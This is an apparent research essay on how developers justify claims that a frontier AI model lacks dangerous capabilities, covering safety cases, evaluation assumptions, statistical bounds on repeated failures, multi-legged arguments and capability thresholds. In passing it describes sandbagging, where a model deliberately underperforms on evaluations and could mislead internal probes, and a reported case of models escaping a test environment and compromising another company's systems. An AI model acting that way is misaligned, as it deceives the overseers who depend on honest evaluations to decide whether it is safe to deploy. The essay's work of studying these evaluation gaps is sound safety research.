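# Evidence other than capability evaluations that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

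## Inability claims and the capability evaluations behind them

An inability claim about an AI model is the claim that the model cannot cause a stated harm even if someone removes its safeguards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, make such claims about catastrophic harms such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. They base these claims mainly on capability evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and infer from its performance what it can do. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it is too weak to be dangerous. Investigators could also look for evidence in the model's internal workings, training data, computing budget and design. The need for this other evidence depends on how well evaluations alone can support an inability claim.

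### Safety cases

A developer who wants to justify a release can set out the inability claim in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The format comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, and spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics complained at the time that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to think through everything that could go wrong with their own systems.

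In a safety case, the developer must overturn the presumption that the system is unsafe. The case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is that the model crosses none of a list of capability red lines. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. Even so, there is a large gap between the evidence and the objective, because an evaluation report records a model's scores on some tasks, and nobody has a reliable way to turn such scores into a yearly probability of mass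 death.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way AI makes the exercise harder. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, so they know beforehand what it should do and can check each part against the specification. Nobody specifies in advance what a large language model will be able to do. The model learns to predict text, and its developers discover its capabilities afterwards by trying things out.

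*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four families, using the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). If an inability argument is sound, nobody has to watch the model or guess at its motives, and the model would be harmless even if its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) were on the open internet.

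### From a harm to a failed test

Clymer and colleagues lay out a standard structure in which a red team (people who play the adversary) first lists strategies that a user, or the model itself, could follow to cause the harm if nothing restrained them. Testing those strategies directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of the strategy could also do. For example, if the worry is that terrorists will get a bioweapon manual from a chatbot, the proxy might be scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a model that might earn money and copy itself across the internet, the proxy might be setting up an account without help on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

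Developers then fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks, which means training it further, for example on demonstrations by people who do the tasks well, and see whether it still fails. Failure supports the inability claim only if fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the criminals and AI systems it stands in for.

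Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) divide capability testing into four steps in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They write about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but they think the same steps apply to most evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

1. Evaluators map the capabilities that lead to the harm. The map is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from one capability to another and never loop back: the ability to find a software flaw feeds into the ability to exploit it, which feeds into the ability to take over a network.
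2. They choose tasks that measure each capability on the map.
3. They run the tasks and convert each result into a probability that the model can solve the task.
4. They combine those figures into one probability that the model has the dangerous capability at the top of the map.

Few evaluators do all of this explicitly. Balesni and colleagues concede that evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities. Leaving the graph undrawn makes it hard to notice that something is missing from it.

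*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the pattern to cyberattacks. Its starting objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is deliberately qualitative because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. The template divides this objective into risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

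The proxy tasks for this risk model are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to recover a hidden string of characters. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators measure how people of different skill levels perform on the same exercises. The system counts as incapable if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". Evaluators can test this with software agents that attempt the exercises automatically, or with human uplift experiments, in which people attempt them with the AI system's help. The two methods can give different results, since an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent on the model that outperforms a person chatting with it.

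The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* replaces a broad claim at each level with a narrower one that evidence can support. Each time, the developer must also claim that the narrower version leaves nothing out. Goemans and colleagues mark these additional claims but leave several as assumptions without support, including that they have identified all the main ways a test can miss a capability. The paper describes its argument as the one people make implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe, so a developer who publishes only the scores makes the same assumptions without stating them.

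### Six assumptions

Six of them matter most. Balesni and colleagues state four, under slightly different names: threat coverage, task coverage, task relevance and sufficient elicitation. The fifth, persistence, is one of the claims in Clymer and colleagues' standard structure. The sixth, threshold placement, concerns whether the pass mark is adequate. It appears in the cyber template and raises further problems about how to define a dangerous capability.

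| Assumption | What the evaluators take for granted | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | They have identified every capability through which the model could cause the harm. | They prepare for familiar kinds of cyberattack, and an attacker uses the model for a kind nobody has seen. |
| Task coverage | Their tasks cover all those capabilities, or failure on the tested ones predicts failure on the rest. | The suite measures how well a model finds software flaws and contains no task on exploiting them. |
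| Task relevance | Performance on the tasks predicts performance in the world. | A model fails a written exam on pathogens but can still talk a novice through a stalled experiment. |
| Sufficient elicitation | They have brought out performance close to the model's ceiling. | A model fails with a plain prompt and succeeds once an attacker gives it a code interpreter and several retries. |
| Threshold placement | The pass mark lies below the point at which danger begins. | A model scores just under the apprentice level, and that much help already lets a novice do serious damage. |
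| Persistence | The model stays incapable throughout its deployment. | Someone fine-tunes a published model on laboratory protocols, and it learns the steps it lacked. |

Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for establishing threat coverage. The cyber template deals with this gap by splitting attacks into conventional ones, which developers can test for, and novel ones, for which they monitor after release and keep an emergency plan. This is sensible, but for novel attacks it provides a promise to react rather than evidence of inability. Goemans and colleagues admit that the reaction may come too late, particularly for open models, which a developer cannot recall once people have copied them.

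Task relevance is weakest where the real task is most dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of bioweapons. Nobody can check whether an amateur could build one with an AI system's help, so evaluators check whether the system helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen. Building a weapon also takes a good deal of practical skill that the test doesn't measure, and the test could overstate or understate how much the system would help.

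Elicitation means getting a model's best performance. Evaluators vary the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding (software that lets the model work in steps and act on the results), and fine-tune. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked demonstrations, the gold standard for inability arguments. They regard failure after such training as strong evidence of incapacity, at least for the strategies the demonstrations contain. But they note that this evidence can mislead if the model could do the task by a route the demonstrators never used, if the training run went badly, or if the demonstrations were too few or too alike. Goemans and colleagues add that a state's intelligence service may have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities.

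All of these failures come from the evaluators' insufficient effort or bad luck. Goemans and colleagues call them "prosaic" under-elicitation and distinguish them from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a capability evaluation.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) is more pessimistic about elicitation. It argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the ceiling. Scores on some benchmarks have kept rising with the same underlying model because people found better ways to use it. Clymer and colleagues agree that a failed test does not fix a ceiling. They want a margin of safety, shown by a model that also fails much easier versions of the task, so that it would stay harmless even if its true ceiling were somewhat higher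 than the tests suggest. The remaining disagreement is about how wide that margin must be, and there is very little basis for deciding.

An inability claim also needs a margin for later improvement, because models change after release. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that could not help with a biological weapon when evaluators tested it, but that later learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the missing steps. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year's improvement in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once developments exceed that allowance, the safety case expires and the developer must write a new one.

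### What a run of failures can show

One genuine success on a capability test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it on that occasion, with those prompts and tools. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats the highest level of danger that a set of evaluations uncovers as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is, whereas an inability claim needs an upper bound.

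Repeated failures do set a limited upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures at 95% confidence, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Fifty failures in fifty attempts give an upper bound of 5.8%, and three hundred straight failures give a bound of about 1%.

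A 5.8% success rate does not amount to incapacity if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. At that rate, twelve independent attempts give slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials are needed in tests that count a model's harmful outputs. The same arithmetic applies to tests that count successes. If the true rate is 1 in 100, an evaluator needs 299 trials to keep the chance of seeing no harmful outputs below 5%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs roughly 3,000. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful prompts. Zero harmful outputs on it would rule out only rates above 0.57% with 95% confidence, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time.

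Those figures assume independent trials, but trials in real test suites are seldom independent. Many tasks are written from a few templates, so a model that fails one task in a family tends to fail the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred tasks then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur notes that this substitution is only approximate. The reduction is even greater for expert probing, where a hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial because each attempt builds on the last.

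*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at ICML 2026, treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator first sets a success rate p₀ that would be too high, then tests whether k successes in n trials justify concluding that the true rate is below it. In a sequential version, the evaluator checks the running tally and stops once it is decisive, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since each added test is another chance of a false all-clear. Under the simplest such correction, an evaluator who wants to clear ten capabilities at a 1% threshold, with 5% overall error, needs about 530 straight failures on each instead of 299. When they applied their tests to published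 evaluation data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

More trials would reduce that uncertainty, but they can't fix an unsuitable test. Kaur makes the formal point that a run of zeros on tasks from one distribution places no limit on the rate under another, unless something links the two. A capability could appear only on inputs that the test almost never samples but real users constantly provide. Ten thousand failures with a poor prompt bound the success rate only for that prompt. More trials also don't reveal threats that nobody listed, correct a misplaced pass mark, or show what the model will be able to do after somebody modifies it. Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects that never turn up in a trial. *Systematic reviews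 of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends the rule of three for such cases, but it also tells them to check how thorough the detection methods were.

Elicitation, at least, can be checked. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and recording how often the procedure brings it out. If an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor falls to 1.5. These percentages are illustrative. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost none report how often the procedure succeeds on them. The check would also overstate how well the procedure works if the model under test,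 unlike the reference model, behaved differently when it inferred that someone was evaluating it.

Negative results can still be strong evidence when a model is weak. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fails so badly at anything dangerous that no plausible error in the tests would matter, and Clymer and colleagues use it as their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The AI Security Institute considers the cyber template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects confidence in it to fall as scores approach the thresholds, because small doubts about the tasks, the pass mark or sandbagging can then reverse the conclusion. In some areas, the argument no longer works for the strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised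 systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses the incident to introduce dangerous-capability testing. Developers have to defend inability claims separately for each harm, and the claim that those models lack dangerous cyber capabilities is hard to defend.

### Evidence from outside the tests

For any rate of harmful outputs below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 independent trials without a harmful output would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Nobody has established that a catastrophic category lies in that range, but if one does, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

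Balesni and colleagues write in a footnote that one could, in theory, argue inability from an understanding of the system instead of from capability evaluations. There are four main candidates for such evidence. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might show that those needed for a dangerous skill are missing. Training-data filtering, which removes dangerous material, and provenance records, which document what remains, might show that the model never had the chance to learn the skill. Compute and scaling trends might show that the model is well below the scale at which the skill appears in other models. The model's architecture, or basic design, might make an ability impossible, just as GPT-2 cannot process audio.

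All four kinds of evidence are non-behavioral, meaning they concern the model's internals, data, compute or design rather than its performance on tasks. That alone does not make them independent of the evaluations, because someone still has to decide which skill to look for inside the network, which documents to remove and which scale counts as dangerous. If the evaluations are wrong, can any of the four still support an inability claim, or would the same mistaken assumption undermine them all?

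## How much a second line of evidence adds when assumptions are shared

Safety engineers use the term "leg" for a line of argument and evidence that supports a claim on its own, and they call an argument with several legs multi-legged. Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used a two-legged argument for its protection software. One leg covered how engineers had developed the program, and the other covered analysis and testing of the finished product. An AI developer who supplements capability evaluations with a study of the model's internals or a record of its training data makes the same kind of argument. If the developer drops the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability as soon as any leg suggests otherwise, a false claim will stand only if every leg is wrong.

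### Independence and covariance

A line of evidence misses when it points to absence although the model has the capability. For an inability claim, two lines of evidence are independent if, when the capability is present, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. The definition covers only models that have the capability because two accurate lines of evidence will agree about almost every model that lacks it, simply because both are right, and only overlap between their mistakes is a problem.

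Let A be a miss by one leg and B a miss by the other, with all probabilities taken on the supposition that the capability is present. Then

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the rate at which both legs miss minus the rate at which both would miss if they were independent. It is positive when the same circumstances tend to make both miss. It can be negative if one leg tends to be right where the other is wrong.

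Suppose two lines of evidence each miss a capability the model has 10% of the time. If they are independent, both miss 1% of the time. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that both miss whenever it is false. When the assumption is true, each line misses 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. If those remaining misses are independent, the chance that both lines miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3% (the two 5.3% figures match only because of the numbers chosen). The covariance between the two lines' misses is 0.043, and the second line roughly halves the risk of a miss, whereas an independent one would cut it tenfold.

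To turn miss rates into confidence in the claim, assume a 20% prior probability that the model has the capability and no false alarms from either leg. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the capability is present after one reassuring result from a leg with a 10% miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or 2.4%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Evidence, all of it pointing to absence | Chance of missing a present capability | Probability that the capability is present |
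|---|---|---|
| One leg | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two legs with a shared assumption | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Two independent legs | 1% | 0.25% |
| One leg, plus an independent leg that misses half the time | 5% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that a method that misses half of dangerous models, but for reasons unrelated to the evaluations' weakness, adds slightly more than a good method that shares that weakness. The developer cannot make up the difference by adding more methods that rely on the same assumption. They all miss the capability in the 5% of cases where the assumption is false, so the probability that the capability is present never falls below 1.2%.

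### Different evidence and different assumptions

Engineers had relied on multi-legged arguments for years without any theory of how much confidence they add. Bloomfield and Littlewood proposed a tentative one in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and in a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). They distinguish two possible weaknesses in a leg, too little evidence and false assumptions needed to interpret the evidence.

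Their example is a protection system that must have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when it is needed. If engineers run 4,603 tests without a failure, they can be 99% confident that the system meets the target, provided that the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Running more tests would reduce the doubt that comes from limited testing, but not the doubt about whether the tests resemble real use.

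Let a be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood conservatively count the claim as false whenever its support rests on false assumptions, which makes the total doubt at most a(1 − p) + p. If a and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and a single leg gives 81% confidence. With a second leg of the same strength, the doubt becomes a(1 − r) + r, where r is the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the two sets always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.

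The formula gives two sound legs no more credit than one, so it never allows confidence above 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which two sound legs make the claim certain. Independent legs then give 97.2%, which they think may be unrealistically optimistic. They get 98.1% by pairing the test leg with a mathematical proof that the program contains no faults. The proof establishes the claim if its own assumptions hold, so the limits of the test evidence matter only if those assumptions fail. This calculation also treats the two legs' assumptions as independent.

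Two test suites written by different companies provide different evidence about an AI model. But if both companies prompt the model badly, the suites' agreement adds little, because both rely on the assumption that elicitation was sufficient, one of the six assumptions behind an evaluation-based inability claim. Two analyses of the same data, however, can rest on quite different assumptions. The number of data sources is therefore a poor measure of the number of separate lines of evidence.

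Two lines of evidence can also be dependent when they share no premise. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers who discover that their tests misrepresented real use have learned that they did not understand the system well. They should then be less sure that they wrote the right specification for the proof. The same would hold for a laboratory that found it had badly misjudged how its model acquires skills.

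In principle, designers can aim for negative covariance by giving the second leg assumptions that are most secure where the first leg's are least secure. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be more feasible for arguments than for software, since people may know the weak points of an argument better than those of a program. But they expect that a leg which assumes less will usually need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

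### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, work through a fuller model with the same two kinds of leg. The testing leg depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The proof leg depends on the specification that engineers verify the program against. Littlewood and Wright write the probability that the oracle and the specification are both wrong as the product of their separate probabilities plus a covariance, and then vary the covariance.

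In one example, the oracle and the specification each have an 80% chance of being correct, but there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The doubt about the safety claim is 12% with the proof alone and 7.4% with the tests alone. Adding the proof to the tests lowers it only slightly, to 6.2%.

In a second, much more encouraging example, whose result Littlewood and Wright feature in their abstract, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. But they assign a probability of only 10% to the oracle and the specification both being wrong, when independence would give 17.5%. The covariance is therefore negative, a favorable case that designers can seldom count on. Reversing its sign and keeping everything else the same raises the doubt to about 9% under their formula.

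They also found cases in which a second favourable result should lower confidence. In one, an assessor starts out 80% confident that the system is safe. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Yet an assessor who has both results should be only 96.7% confident, so adding the proof to the tests raises the remaining doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

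In this model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification, but very few programs are good enough to pass against a correct one, so a pass is evidence that the specification is wrong. Because the assessor believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, the pass is also evidence that the test results are unreliable. The probability that both the specification and the oracle are wrong rises from about 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the proof.

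Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever hold them. The mechanism could still apply to AI models. If a method for finding skills inside a network found no trace of biology in a model trained on most of the public internet, the most likely explanation would be that the method doesn't work. Anyone who had used the same method to support other negative findings would have to doubt those as well.

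### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tested whether teams working separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

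Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

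Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, at least two programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

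The common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. Their result covers one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

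*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

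Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. This is a good reason to think a partly dependent second line of evidence is worth having. The benefit came from outvoting errors that the other programs did not share. A single bad program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the others rarely made the same errors. Voting could not remove a mistake that two members of a trio shared, and nearly a third of the trios still failed on some inputs, the worst of them on 419.

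In the two-leg example, the benefit of the second leg shrinks quickly as the shared assumption becomes more likely to be false. Suppose each leg's miss rate stays at 10%. If the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, both legs miss 1.8% of the time, so the second leg cuts the risk by a factor of more than five. At 5% the factor is about two, and at 9% the second leg adds almost nothing. Partly dependent legs are useful when most of each leg's errors are its own, as with a probe that sometimes fails because of noise in its training examples, or a test suite with a few badly written questions. They are of little use when the main reason to doubt the evaluations is also the main reason to doubt the evidence meant to support them.

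### Links that must all hold

Besides alternative legs, a safety case contains claims that must all be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for a seven-component fragment of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer must be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If the developer is 95% confident in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%.

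Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for components that require judging uncertain future events. They expect a complete case to be harder still. Their calculation treats the claims as independent and requires all of them to be true. They suggest that several diverse arguments for a single component might improve the result.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives a formula for that improvement. It distinguishes complementary arguments, which a claim needs together, from alternative arguments, each of which supports the claim separately. For alternative arguments, the formula multiplies the doubts, so 75% confidence from one and 50% from another leave a doubt of 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5% combined confidence. By this formula, two alternative arguments of 92% each would raise confidence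 in one of Barrett and colleagues' components above 99.3%.

Multiplying the doubts, however, is valid only if they are independent. If both arguments depend on an assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and nothing else supports the component if that assumption is false, confidence in the component cannot exceed 95%, but the formula would still give 99.4%. An assessor cannot detect this error from the output, so they have to look for shared assumptions before using the formula.

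### A test for hidden overlap

One way to look for overlap between lines of evidence is to describe a specific scenario in which the model has the dangerous capability, then ask which lines would still suggest that it doesn't. If several would, they share a way of failing in that scenario, even if they use different data and different specialists produced them. The scenario must be specific enough to work out what a filter or a probe would have shown. For example, "the model knows how to exploit this kind of software flaw and deliberately fails questions about it" is specific enough, while "the tests were inadequate" is too vague.

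If a model sandbags by deliberately answering badly, the capability evaluation misses what it knows. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, may miss it too. Suppose researchers trained the probe to recognize whether the model knows how to exploit a flaw, and labeled the training examples by whether the model answered correctly. The deliberate failures would have trained the probe to report that the model lacks knowledge it has. A complete record of the training data avoids this problem because compiling it did not require the model's cooperation. If the record lists thousands of worked exploits, that is a warning sign even when the model answers badly.

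The results also feed into the calculation. For each state, the assessor estimates its probability given that the capability is present, multiplies that by the miss rate of every leg in that state, and adds up the products. The two-leg example did this for two states, one in which the shared assumption was false and one in which it was true. Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if, within each state, the legs miss independently of each other. Otherwise, the assessor has to divide the state again. A developer can rarely put reliable numbers on these states, but even a rough ranking shows where another leg would help most. The best candidate is a leg that would give a warning in the most likely state where all the existing ones miss.

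The test finds only overlaps that someone can describe, and the students in Virginia and California probably would not have listed their shared misconceptions about geometry in advance. The test is therefore better at showing that legs are dependent than at showing that they are independent. An assessor who finds no overlap should still allow for some covariance, particularly where the same people chose what every leg would look for.

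## How the dangerous capability is defined, and why every kind of evidence inherits the definition

"The ability to cause a catastrophe" is too broad to look for in a model, so safety teams first have to describe a narrower ability. They usually start from a harm, such as mass deaths from a released virus. They then write a threat model, which names who would cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. They use it to derive a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. They need this threshold before they can choose proxy tasks and set a pass mark.

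### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its safety framework on if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards if a model exceeds a given level of ability. Version 2.2 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

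An appendix described the threat model, in which the attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. Anthropic compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. This is still far from a test, because it doesn't specify how much help counts as significant. In footnotes, Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a list of specific capabilities of concern but treated the list as sensitive, so the public could not check the tests against it.

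For AI research, Anthropic went further and named a proxy. The lower of its two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. This proxy is sensible because a model that could replace a researcher could presumably do those tasks. But Anthropic did not say how many tasks make a wide range. The inference would also fail for a model that sped up research in some other way, such as by proposing much better experiments.

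Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps much of the wording on weapons and changes the rest considerably.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, attackers with basic training | Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
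| Weapons, skilled teams | Substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state program | Replacing the rare specialist a well-funded team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |
| AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher; at a higher level, dramatically accelerating AI development | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
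| Tests named in advance | Two-to-eight-hour software tasks for AI research; none for weapons | None |

Anthropic now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly. The change is less abrupt than the two texts suggest, because Anthropic had already stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024. Predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger alarms too early, and its most accurate tests kept changing. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

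Threshold placement, the assumption that the pass mark lies below the point where danger begins, is hard to defend when the threshold moves. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher but not the whole research staff would cross the lower threshold of 2025 but might stay below that of 2026. Anthropic revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much, Anthropic would not count that as the dramatic acceleration it is looking for. Whether a model meets this part of the definition therefore depends partly on events outside the model.

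A developer can define the terms of a threshold more exactly, but doing so shows how much the original wording left open. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) splits Amazon's version of the weapons threshold into separate criteria for the attacker, the attack and the model's contribution. It defines a non-expert in biology as someone who has completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a biology degree. Amazon's group therefore excludes biology graduates, although Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background. Amazon's criteria also require the attack to aim at 100 or more casualties, far fewer than most people would call a catastrophe.

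### What the other evidence takes from the definition

Evidence from a model's internals, training data, compute or design doesn't require test answers from the model, but it still requires a description of the ability. Researchers training a probe need examples labeled by whether the ability is present. A developer filtering training data needs a description of what to remove, which may become the instructions for a classifier that sorts documents. Forecasters extrapolating a trend need a score to plot and a level at which the score indicates danger. Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a model needed full testing, and even that measure depended on a choice of datasets relevant to the company's thresholds. Engineers arguing from architecture need to know which operation the harm requires, since a proof that the model cannot perform an operation is useful only if the attacker needs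 that operation.

Some thresholds are defined so that none of this evidence could show whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's 2025 weapons threshold, for example, concerned the difference between what attackers could do with the model and what they could do with the 2023 internet. That difference depends on the attackers and on public information as well as on the model, so even a complete account of the model's internals would not be enough to determine it.

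### A threshold written around the wrong skill

Suppose a developer defines the biological threshold as the ability to recall facts about dangerous pathogens and how laboratories handle them. A determined amateur could collect most of those facts from published papers. The main obstacle for amateurs in this example is troubleshooting. When an experiment fails, they cannot work out why, and they give up. The developer's model recalls few facts about pathogens, but it can usually find the faulty step when a user pastes in a protocol and describes what went wrong.

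If a developer defines the dangerous capability as knowledge of dangerous pathogens, every kind of evidence can miss the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Evaluators test the model's knowledge of pathogens, and it fails. Interpretability researchers train a probe to detect when a model is retrieving a fact about a pathogen, and they find almost no such retrieval. Their labeled examples don't cover diagnosing a failed experiment, so the probe wasn't trained to detect that. The data team removes documents about dangerous pathogens and confirms from provenance records that hardly any remain. It keeps cell culture textbooks and forum threads in which students ask why their cells died, because these contain nothing dangerous, and the model learns to troubleshoot from them.

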